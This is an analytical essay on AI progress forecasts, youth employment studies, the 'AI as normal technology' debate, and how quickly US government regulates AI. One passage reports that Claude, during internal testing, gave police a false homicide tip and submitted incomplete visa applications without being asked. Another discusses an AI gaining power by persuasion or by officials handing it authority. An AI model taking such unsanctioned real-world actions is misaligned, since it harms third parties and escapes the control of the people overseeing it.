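The doubling does matter under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and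 its overall pace, not because of anything it had observed in current models.

### Scoring the forecasts

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for hype. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of his own and others' forecasts with what had happened, and concluded that he had been too cautious. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI the most.

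| Measure | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
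| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks in which people use AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: nothing large | Nothing large |

The misses on capabilities are less independent than they look. Todd writes that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and his forecasts often fell between continued fast progress and a slowdown. The fast progress did last, so everyone who had predicted a slowdown was wrong about several benchmarks at once. He also thinks he misread the shape of the curve. The same amount of progress that raises a score from 2% to 4% would raise it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

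Forecasts of the math result were wrong in a different way. In the December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, the median forecast was off by 28 years. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. In March 2025, Klein passed on a warning that AGI would arrive in two to three years. Applying Todd's rule to that warning would put AGI between 2027 and 2034. This extrapolation is weak, since Todd derived the rule from short-term forecasts about much narrower things.

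Economists care about the bottom rows of the table. Almost everyone expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but almost everyone correctly expected it to have little effect on the economy. The share of tasks that use AI, 5.7%, is higher than forecast, but more than nine in ten tasks still involve no AI.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. The combined growth rate rose because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total, without either Anthropic or OpenAI speeding up. OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic at about ten, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that customers were adopting AI faster and faster. In October, a news item in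 AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections.

### Young workers

Klein pressed Clark on Amodei's warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Economists have looked for the first signs of this among people in their early twenties, and three studies from 2026 reach different conclusions.

In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026). The gap could mean that exposed jobs disappeared, or that they failed to grow while other jobs did.

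The Banque de France found a smaller change in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. A large percentage fall in hiring can have little effect on headcount. If a firm of 100 people hires three young people in a year instead of its usual four, its hiring of young people falls by 25% but its headcount by only 1%.

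Statistics Canada's findings, reported by Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), are the hardest to reconcile with the AI explanation. The agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have been hurting young Canadians. A general slump can't by itself explain the Stanford gap, though, because it should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. Another cause could explain the gap only if it mainly affected exposed jobs, as a correction after technology companies' 2021 hiring boom might.

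The studies make it plausible that AI has begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some occupations. They neither support nor rule out a forecast that half of those jobs will disappear. They also barely help to distinguish fast timelines from slow ones, since even in *AI 2027*, a fast-timeline scenario, the employment figures give no clear warning.

### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of *AI 2027*, offer an explanation for this mixture of astonishing models and an ordinary economy in *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will change the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor.

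The essay distinguishes four stages that phrases like "AI progress" conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then decide to adopt the products, and finally, during diffusion, whole organizations change how they work. Narayanan uses programming as an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay. The language model is the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters. The last stage might be software that adapts to each person to an extreme degree, but nobody has reached that stage yet.

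Model development, product development and adoption each has its own limit on how fast it can go, and a benchmark measures progress only in the first. A model's test score can double without anyone having built a working product, and a hospital can take years to rewrite its procedures around a product that works. This is why Narayanan warns that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful.

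In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had warmed to their view because GPT-5 was a letdown that they might not have understood it. Their argument never depended on models falling short, whereas Marcus's rested largely on what language models can't do. The mathematical proofs of 2026, which embarrassed Marcus, therefore do little to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

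They go on to say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and that it is a very weak claim. The idea that inventions need time to spread is nearly a truism, but "decades" is a forecast that could be wrong. Their policy advice also depends on that forecast. They want government to build resilience, the ability to respond quickly to harms nobody foresaw, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is normal. Resilience is good advice if harms arrive slowly enough for institutions to keep up, but if they arrive within a year or two, it may mean responding only after the damage is done.

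Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that such surprises are inevitable. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast what 2026 would look like. They say his technical predictions were eerily accurate but his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo himself conceded. Hardly anyone expected AI companions to become popular, and the flood of AI election manipulation that many people predicted had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025. An abundance writer who trusts the scaling curves should be much less sure about how further AI progress will affect jobs or politics.

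*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that benchmarks don't always measure usefulness, that models are not reliable at everything they can do, and that diffusion is slow where safety is at stake. It objects that a technology which might change what it means to be human is not normal in any helpful sense. That may be so, but a technology that profound can still take 40 years to spread.

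### Intelligence and power

Klein and Thompson, who wrote *Abundance*, have both taken the argument seriously. In May, Thompson (2026) asked "Is artificial intelligence normal?" in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* and presented Narayanan and Kapoor as an answer to both boosters and doomers. Klein interviewed Narayanan that October in *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

Introducing the interview on The Ezra Klein Show, Klein contrasted Narayanan's view with the idea that AI is something like a new species. If that idea is right, it undermines Narayanan's comparisons with earlier technologies such as electricity, which had no goals of their own.

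Narayanan first gave his reply to that challenge on Hard Fork, in the month the essay came out. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), he said that power belongs to an AI system and its environment together, and that "that environment is something that we control". An AI that designs a drug cannot approve it, and one that finds a flaw in a bank's software still needs a connection to the bank. Access, money and legal authority come from people. Because these limits lie outside the AI, it can't remove them by improving its own design, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect their framework to hold even under recursive self-improvement.

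Patel (2026) agrees with part of this. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* starts from a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains. A friend pointed out to him that, by that definition, the most intelligent person in the world would be Donald Trump, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. All three are obviously competent, but their power comes largely from the millions of people who carry out their orders.

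The example can also make a reader more worried. Stalin, whom Patel mentions too, gained his army by persuading, outmaneuvering and frightening people who already had power, and an AI might gain a lot of power through persuasion alone. Or it might not need to persuade anyone. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials hand authority to Agent-5 because its advice is good. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI "are (and should be) external". The "should be" matters because people control the environment only as long as they keep refusing access that would be profitable to grant.

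### Patel's replies to objections

In November Patel published an essay on why he expects recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence by 2030. So many people objected that he and his general manager, Max Farrens, recorded a second piece, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

A reader named Jim, who used AI every day at work, said he was seeing nothing of the kind and asked whether Patel had a real job where he did the same. Patel agreed with most of Jim's criticism. He uses the models daily and said they are still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". He had spent a year and a half arguing that the models are less useful because they can't learn on the job.

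Patel argues that AI research is one of the exceptions. AI does best where a computer can check the result, which is why it improved so quickly in mathematics, and he thinks AI research has plenty of checkable results too. If AI gets very good at AI research, a single year could bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. The resulting models would be better at everything, including video editing. On this view, the slow progress Jim sees in his office is a poor guide to what is coming.

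Cindy Wu objected that defining the right measure is most of the work. If researchers choose a poor one, the AI will learn to score well on it without getting better at what they care about. Patel answered that good measures exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which the first stage of training improves directly. Others are how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open math problems it can solve. He added that methods developed for one purpose tend to work for others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

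Farrens asked where the training data would come from. Patel had paid for a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps $100,000. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. Neither task requires expertise in medicine or law, so Patel thinks an AI that is good only at AI research could do both.

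This answers Farrens well but Wu only in part. The study covers only the first stage of training, and Patel's video editor shows that a model can improve greatly on every available measure and still be unable to do a common job. It does count in his favor that GPT-6 does nearly everything better than GPT-3 did, although nobody had a formal measure for most of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this and reply that Patel has explained only invention, the first stage. A much better model in 2028 would still have to become a product that a hospital trusts.

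### When the inventor is also the customer

AI labs can adopt AI with very little delay because they invent the model, build the product and use it on their own work, often before anyone outside has seen it. The stages that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades in the wider economy take weeks in a lab. METR's finding therefore poses the most serious challenge to their view of any finding in 2026. It doesn't refute their view, because a lab can improve its models twice as fast without changing how a single insurance company operates. But they tell policymakers to worry less about the speed of development because there will be time to act at the deployment stage, and that time shrinks if models improve faster than anyone outside can adapt.

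According to AI Forecast Ledger, Ars Technica reported in October on a study which found that coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review the code. That is consistent with slow adoption. Anthropic hit the same bottleneck and overhauled its review process, which suggests that a determined organization can sometimes remove the obstacle quickly, and AI labs are more determined than most.

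Narayanan and Kapoor also write that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That claim has become harder to defend. In October, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude during testing and internal use, with no customer involved. Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website. The claim would still hold if internal use counts as deployment, but then deployment begins inside the lab, before any regulator or buyer has had a say.

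Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet after the police had received the tip. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of external limit, which does not require a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

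## The argument that slow government is doubly dangerous

Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet on its own authority. If the federal government wanted every AI lab to do the same, it would need a new law or regulation, and the abundance writers have long complained that Washington takes years to produce either. Applied to AI, their complaint becomes an argument with four premises:

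1. AI changes quickly. Klein (2023), in *My View on A.I.*, expected the pace of change to become "far faster than is safe for society".
2. Government responds only after a long delay. In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein told Buchanan that it was too slow to modernize its technology, to work across agencies or to change how it does things. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explains where much of the time goes.
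3. During the delay, harms go unmanaged. Klein pressed Buchanan on this over jobs.
4. The same delay holds back the benefits of AI and keeps agencies from using it themselves. Klein made the point about benefits with drug trials, and Pahlka's essay is about the agencies.

If all four hold, slow government fails to stop bad things and gets in the way of good ones. People who fear AI and people who are eager for it then both have reason to want a faster government.

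On jobs, Klein imagined a 19-year-old studying marketing. Established firms might take years to reorganize around AI, but a new firm could start with one person overseeing seven AI systems, and unemployment among marketing graduates might triple. He asked what ideas the White House had ready. Buchanan said that any robust response would need Congress, which was "not in the cards at all", so his colleagues had treated the question more as an intellectual exercise than as policy. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises. In this case the delay began before any formal procedure, because nobody had made a proposal to review.

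### How a flexible law becomes a checklist

Pahlka uses the term "cascade of rigidity" to describe how flexible laws become fixed requirements as they pass down through layers of administration. Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which gives government software teams a menu of about 300 security controls. A competent team should choose the controls that suit its project and spend its time implementing and testing those. But Pahlka writes that teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch.

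This happens because several layers of managers must approve even a simple website, and hardly anyone above the team itself knows which controls matter. To accept a shorter list, each manager would have to trust distant colleagues whose work they don't understand. Compliance officers have every reason to insist on the full list, because if hackers get in, nobody will care that the team thought controls 210 to 244 were irrelevant. One refusal is enough to bring back all 300 controls. If five people must sign and each has an 80% chance of accepting a shorter list, the chance that all five accept it is only about a third.

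The checklist adds months, and sometimes years, to a project. It also takes time away from testing, which Pahlka thinks makes the software less secure. She says the law itself is fine as written. In her account, Congress's intention gets lost even though everyone acts sensibly, given what they would be blamed for.

Pahlka expected the same thing to happen to the safeguards in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. These required agencies to consult the public, study the effects on equity, and let people appeal an AI's decision or opt out of it. She thought them reasonable in the abstract. But the Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and the new guidance seemed to require it to let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes. Consultation could also be slow. She cited a Government Accountability Office average of four years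 for the usual notice-and-comment process, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's comments.

Much of this was prediction, and President Trump repealed the order before anyone could see whether it was right. The four-year average describes new regulations, and agencies might have consulted the public about AI much faster. She also worried that draft guidance implied agencies must consider dropping an AI system after negative feedback, but a later White House version made clear that such feedback did not automatically end a project. Her account of FISMA is more persuasive because it describes what teams already go through. It shows how a delay can arise without anyone intending it, but not how much of Washington's slowness arises that way, and some of that slowness has other causes, such as Congress failing to agree on a bill.

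### Drug trials and the government's own AI

Klein thought Vice President Vance was right to say, in his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, that people don't talk enough about AI's opportunities. In medicine, for example, if AI proposes promising drug molecules much faster, testing will become the bottleneck, because each molecule will still need laboratory animals and human volunteers, and both are already hard to get. He suggested preparing now, for instance with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Buchanan basically agreed. He said the White House had started to discuss clinical trials in 2023 and 2024, and he pointed to new biology models as a sign that the problem was no longer hypothetical.

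The logic is the same as in Clark's account of coding at Anthropic, where the slowest remaining step set the pace. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. Even if AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait two-thirds as long as before. But a good part of those eight years may be unrelated to procedure. Researchers who want to know whether a cancer drug keeps people alive for five years need about five years to find out. Klein's proposals could help by shortening the search for volunteers and the wait between stages, but even a perfectly efficient regulator would look slow next to AI.

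Klein jokingly asked whether anyone in the White House had asked Claude to write a brief of options on job losses. Buchanan said they definitely hadn't, "because we had to get over government use of AI." Klein called that slightly damning.

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, goes further in the think tank's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, arguing that extra layers of process and oversight on the public sector's use of AI tangibly raise "the risk of systemic government failure". He has in mind a government that falls behind everyone else. A tax office that reads returns by hand, for example, will struggle with companies whose AI can restructure their accounts every week. An agency that puts off AI for years may also end up rushing to adopt it during a crisis, with no staff who know how to test it.

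### What a delay costs in doublings

Delay matters more when technology moves faster. If some measure of AI capability doubles every *D* months and a rule takes *L* months to make, the measure will have grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) by the time the rule takes effect.

| Time to make the rule | Growth if capability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
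| 12 months | About 3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | About 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 48 months | About 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

These values are illustrative but not absurd. The five-month doubling time of METR's time horizon falls between the two columns, and the bottom row uses Pahlka's four-year average. The 4,096 figure is not a forecast, since few trends keep doubling at that rate for four years.

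With a four-month doubling time, halving the government's delay from 24 months to 12 cuts AI's growth during the delay from 64-fold to 8-fold. But if AI also starts to double twice as fast, the growth is back at 64-fold. The gap can therefore be narrowed in two ways, and Klein (2023) named both in *This Changes Everything* when he wrote that people must either adapt to AI faster or decide together to slow it down. The abundance argument is mostly about adapting faster, so it depends on how much time reform can save.

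A benchmark doesn't measure harm, though. A model that can do tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. For years, models may be no use to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and then one modest improvement may make them useful. A delay of six doublings could therefore do no harm, while a delay of half a doubling could do a great deal. The formula shows how out of date a rule might be when it takes effect, but not how much harm would result.

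Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A rule that names a particular test score may be obsolete before it takes effect, while a duty to report test results applies whatever the tests find. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article and self-described "defense of doing less", argues that the common law's general-purpose tools are the most powerful for governing new technology. The common law, the body of principles that judges build up case by case, is already in force and doesn't need a new statute for each invention. If a company carelessly releases a product that injures someone, the victim can sue whether the product is a steam engine or an AI agent.

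That is a good answer to the idea that every new capability arrives with no law to govern it. But Pahlka told Cowen (2025), in *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government (Ep. 238)*, that courts do not act quickly, and that if a lawsuit can't get through the system in time, the harm is already done. She was talking about suits against the Trump administration, but the point applies just as well to AI. Judges generally act only after someone has been hurt. That is tolerable when the danger is a faulty appliance, but in a pandemic it would be too late to help.

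### Speed in approving and speed in restraining

The complaint that government is too slow covers two problems, because the same habit of delay can block something useful and let something dangerous through. A new drug needs permission before it goes on sale, so patients don't get it if the regulator does nothing. But a new AI model generally needs no permission, so if government does nothing, the model comes out.

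The remedies differ as well. Cutting steps from drug approval would help patients, but it would not help anyone restrain a dangerous model. Cutting approvals for AI products would make restraint harder, because more products would reach the public before regulators understood them. Hammond, like others who want a faster state, sees no contradiction between deregulation and AI oversight. His theses recommend "targeted regulation with comprehensive deregulation across most sectors", along with close monitoring of the few labs that build the most advanced models. This position is coherent, but a politician can easily deregulate, claim to have made government faster and postpone the monitoring.

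Removing procedure also doesn't create expertise. In the summer of 2020, Pahlka worked on the backlog of unemployment claims at California's Employment Development Department. She later said that no more than a handful of its 5,000 staff understood how its computer systems worked. A colleague corrected her, saying that a handful understood individual pieces but nobody understood how they fit together. The department had by then spent eleven years trying to buy a new system, and even without any purchasing rules it would not have known what to buy.

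AI alone doesn't fill this gap. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field evaluation in which a model identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the model's findings.

Pahlka accepts this objection and builds on it. She compares the argument over strict and loose controls to obsessing about a car's safety features while neglecting driver education, and she writes that "People, not rules, build state capacity." But procedure helps keep capable people out of government. In 2017 a young security researcher named Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. His résumé listed the programming tools he had used. The personnel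 officer who screened it saw no connection with the official job description and rejected him. When the technical team intervened, Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and apply again. The Pentagon hired him only after repeated interventions by increasingly senior officials.

So procedure and capacity are less separate than people who raise the objection assume. Pahlka also reports that compliance and oversight staff far outnumber the people who can build things, who then spend more time reporting than building. Removing some of that reporting would free up capacity the government already pays for, though not enough to make up for skills it never had.

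### Whether DOGE cleared the way

In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was firing staff and dismantling agencies. Klein, who had spent that week in Washington, told Buchanan that he kept hearing a defense of DOGE, including from people he didn't associate with the technology industry. They said that the federal government of six months earlier could never have moved fast enough to use AI, because every decision had to go through too many people, rules and meetings between agencies. They argued that someone had to strip it down and rebuild it, and that DOGE was at least doing the first part, even if its staff didn't know why.

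Buchanan didn't believe this was DOGE's motive. He said Musk understood what AI could do, but Buchanan couldn't see how starting with USAID, the foreign aid agency, would prepare the government to make better AI policy. Klein agreed about DOGE, but he knew fairly well how the federal government worked and agreed with the defense's underlying complaint that it was too slow. "I couldn't agree more," Buchanan said. He added that his White House job had existed because Biden had said AI could not wait for the typical pace of government. But he wanted to be careful and was "not here for stripping it all down".

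Cowen put a better version of the defense to Pahlka in an interview recorded the day Klein's episode came out. Orderly reform had already been given a chance, he said, under Al Gore in the 1990s and again under George W. Bush. He suggested that a large country with separated powers may be able to reform only by breaking things and letting a later administration put some of them back together. The New Deal had also been chaotic, he said, and although the first two years would look terrible, people might be glad of the disruption 8, 12 or 16 years later.

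Pahlka was more sympathetic than her record as a builder of government institutions might suggest. Before the inauguration, she had argued that the Defense Department needed a shock. A senior Air Force official had once told her that cuts of 15 or 20% never changed anybody's behavior there, and that it would take 50%. She objected to where DOGE's cuts fell. She divides an agency into "go energy", the people trying to get something done, and "stop energy", the people and rules that hold them back. Around the team that built Direct File, the tax agency's free filing tool, she saw ten times as much stop energy as go energy. Reformers have to find the stop energy first, she said, "or you're just getting rid of the go energy first".

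Her ratio shows why indiscriminate cuts don't help. If an agency with 10 people building and 100 people checking fires half of them at random, it has 5 builders and 50 checkers left. Each builder still faces ten checkers, all the old rules still apply, and the agency builds half as much. She also worried about losing specialists whose knowledge would be very hard for the government to get back.

Pahlka had no example of successful orderly reform to counter Cowen's history. When he asked whether "responsible disruptive change" was possible, she laughed and said she didn't know. That leaves his challenge partly unanswered, but it doesn't support the claim that DOGE would "allow" agencies to adopt AI. Demolition always makes room for something, so the claim makes no specific prediction. Testing it would require evidence that agencies used AI well because of what DOGE removed, and on Cowen's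 schedule a defender can postpone that test until at least 2033.

### Railroads and nuclear power

In Paris, Vance had also complained that people respond to new technology by being too self-conscious and risk-averse. Buchanan responded that the right amount of safety lets people move faster, and gave the early American railroads as an example. Crashes were common, many people died, and passengers stayed away. Railroads then adopted air brakes, standard track widths, and block signals, which warned train crews when another train was on the same stretch of track. Not all of these changes were popular, but Buchanan believes they made the railroad system of the late 1800s possible.

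Klein countered with the example of nuclear power. A series of accidents, most of which killed few people, badly frightened the public. In response, government regulated the industry so heavily that its advocates say it was "strangled in the crib". Klein said AI was bound to have accidents too, and that things would "go wrong" and "go weird". He wanted to know what arrangements would make people comfortable carrying on afterwards.

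The two histories seem to teach opposite lessons, but in both of them the accidents came first. Railroad engineers and officials responded to crashes with devices that fixed known causes and also let more trains run. In Klein's account of nuclear power, fear did more of the work. Nuclear power is therefore a poor argument for waiting. If it shows anything about timing, it is that a government with no plan on the day of an accident may reach for something crude. (Whether regulation really was the main thing that held nuclear power back is a separate dispute, and Klein was careful to attribute that view to the technology's advocates.)

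Buchanan's answer was to build institutions before an accident happened. He cited the AI Safety Institute, which tested models under voluntary agreements with several labs. The administration had required only that companies share safety test results, which some chief executives estimated took one employee one day. That requirement was far too light to strangle the industry, but it was also a very small demand for a technology that Buchanan compared in importance to nuclear weapons, so it is weak evidence that heavier rules would be as easy to meet. Railroad disasters were also frequent and small enough to learn from, while one sufficiently bad AI accident might not leave a second chance.

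### Mistakes that government writes down early

Even if slowness is dangerous, the usual objection to passing AI laws at once is that they would soon be out of date. Klein summed up this objection when he interviewed Ball in 2026, attributing it to the Trump administration and to Cowen. A rule written in 2024 would be wrong by 2026, and one written in 2026 might be wrong by 2028. Hammond also thinks it unwise to write comprehensive statutes while the basic categories are still changing. A law from 2022 might have covered chatbots in detail and left out agents.

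Pahlka's own theory strengthens the objection. If administrators turn flexible laws into rigid ones, they will do the same to a mistaken law, and Congress rarely fixes the result. She told Cowen that unemployment insurance still has rules dating back to the Social Security Act of 1935, plus thousands of pages of active regulations. A hasty AI law could last as long, so the cascade of rigidity is a reason to worry about fast legislation as well as to want a faster government.

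In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Charlie Bullock (not the Justin Bullock who wrote with Hammond) try to avoid the dilemma by separating the ability to regulate from the decision to do so. Governments can hire experts, collect information from the labs, protect whistleblowers and practice testing models before they know which rules they will need. They can also let an agency update key definitions instead of fixing them in a statute. This costs taxpayers money but requires little of AI companies. The work has to begin early because institutions take a long time to build, and by the time the risks are obvious it may be too late for a measured response.

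This reply supports the original argument more than the others do, because preparing this way shortens the delay without requiring a guess about what the rule should be. In the formula, a government that already has the staff and the data might need 12 months instead of 24. But Winter and Bullock go too far when they say that almost anything that even marginally improves the odds is worth its cost. That would justify nearly any budget and nearly any power, and an agency can misuse powers it acquired as a precaution.

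Others have suggested ways to make early laws less likely to fail. The Fulcrum, a news site about democratic reform, published a proposal to let different labs follow different testing procedures, so that legislators can compare the results and amend the law. It also recommended "sunrise clauses", which delay enforcement until the responsible agency has staff and money and has consulted the companies concerned. Such a clause would prevent a botched launch, but it adds to the delay, and opponents could block the law indefinitely by never funding the agency. StateScoop's *States could use AI to keep their own AI policies up to date* (December 2026) reported that the Aspen Policy Academy wants states to use an AI tool to find gaps in their AI policies as the technology changes. The tool would help states notice outdated rules, but someone would still have to change them, which is usually the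 slow part.

### When slowness protects people

Hammond gave Klein the most uncomfortable objection, even though he also wants agencies to adopt AI faster. Like Ball after him, he points out that American laws rely on patchy enforcement, so if AI makes monitoring cheap, they all become stricter without a vote. If the fine for speeding is $200 and the chance of getting caught is 1%, speeding costs a driver $2 a trip on average. With a camera on every road and an AI watching each one, it costs $200 under the same law.

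Bullock and colleagues call this "perfect enforcement" and cite Tesla's 2022 recall of its self-driving software. Regulators made Tesla recall the software because it rolled slowly through stop signs when the intersection was empty. Human drivers do this constantly, and police mostly ignore it. The software left a record of every instance, so regulators could hold it to a standard that would seem draconian for people.

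When Klein put Hammond's point to Buchanan, Buchanan mostly agreed. He recalled a saying, which he thought existed in both Russian and Chinese, that heaven is high and the emperor is far away. Even under autocrats, people had some freedom because the state couldn't reach everywhere, and AI could take that freedom away. He added that democracies revise their laws partly because people break them. A perfectly enforced ban on some harmless habit might never lose support, because nobody would have seen what life is like without the ban.

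Klein returned to the subject in an interview with Ball a year later. *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he concluded that people credit the law with protecting them from tyranny, when part of that protection comes from the government's inability to absorb so much information. He then suggested that for some purposes, such as mass surveillance, government should lag far behind what AI can do, and Ball agreed. This was a substantial exception to the argument he had made to Buchanan, that government was too slow to adopt new technology.

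Some checks on power also depend on government needing many people to do its work. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that the Senate confirms only the most senior officials, which is sensible as long as any one employee can do only limited damage. A single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. That suggests a case for giving Congress a say before the government deploys such a system, which would deliberately delay deployment.

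Those who want a stronger state have two good replies. The first comes from Bullock and colleagues, who borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson: freedom needs a state strong enough to keep order and protect rights, but not so strong that it crushes everyone else. AI could make a state either too weak or too strong. If criminals and large companies have AI and the government doesn't, citizens lose protection against them without becoming freer.

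The other reply is that the government's lack of capacity doesn't protect people equally. The Internal Revenue Service audits many low-paid workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for an old rule-based program to check. Wealthy people's returns are too complicated for the program, which has helped shield them from audits. Bullock and colleagues think better AI could reduce this disparity.

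These replies justify giving agencies AI for particular jobs, such as auditing complicated tax returns, but not for watching the whole population. They don't solve Hammond's problem with old laws. He proposes a broad liberalization, in which legislators loosen or repeal the laws that nobody would want the government to enforce in full. If agencies get the AI first, all those laws become stricter in practice until Congress acts, so even people who value slow enforcement need a faster legislature.

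## How the US government has performed since 2023

Congress, which Hammond wants to move faster, has left most federal policy on advanced AI to presidents. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described mandatory testing of models before release only as a provision of proposed bills. Presidents can make policy without a vote in Congress, and their successors can reverse it the same way.

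| Action | What created the need | Date of action | Binding on AI companies? | After a change of president |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order | ChatGPT, November 2022 | October 30, 2023 | Yes, for reporting safety tests | Trump repealed it on January 20, 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | ChatGPT, November 2022 | November 2023 | No | Trump's administration renamed it in June 2025 |
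| National security memorandum | Biden's order, which called for it | October 24, 2024 | No, but binding on agencies | In force until June 5, 2026 |
| Trump's order on advanced AI | Claude Mythos, April 2026 | June 2, 2026 | No | Not yet tested |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | AI models' break-ins, disclosed by August 2026 | September 29, 2026 | No | Not yet tested |

How quickly the government responded to AI depends on when the need began, which is partly a matter of opinion. Biden signed his order 11 months after ChatGPT's release. Buchanan, who was already convinced about AI when he entered the White House in 2021, could say that the order took more than two and a half years.

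Governments also delay for different reasons. A government may lack the staff, money or legal power to act. Its leaders may be able to act but unwilling to accept the political consequences. Or they may have different goals from their critics, and would not use a faster government to do what those critics want. The abundance writers' reforms mostly address the first problem. Getting unwilling leaders to act takes political pressure, and settling a disagreement about goals takes a compromise or an election.

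### Biden's order and Trump's

Biden's order required leading developers to report their safety test results to the government. Eleven months is fast for a binding federal requirement, given the four-year average that Pahlka cites for ordinary rulemaking. Biden moved that quickly by bypassing both Congress and the usual procedure, which is also why Trump could end the order with a signature within hours of taking office, less than 15 months after it was issued.

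In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed so good at finding flaws in software that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives. The White House planned to have Trump sign an order about government review of AI models on May 21, with technology executives present. Trump canceled the event because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. The final order gave the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the draft, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft.

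Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

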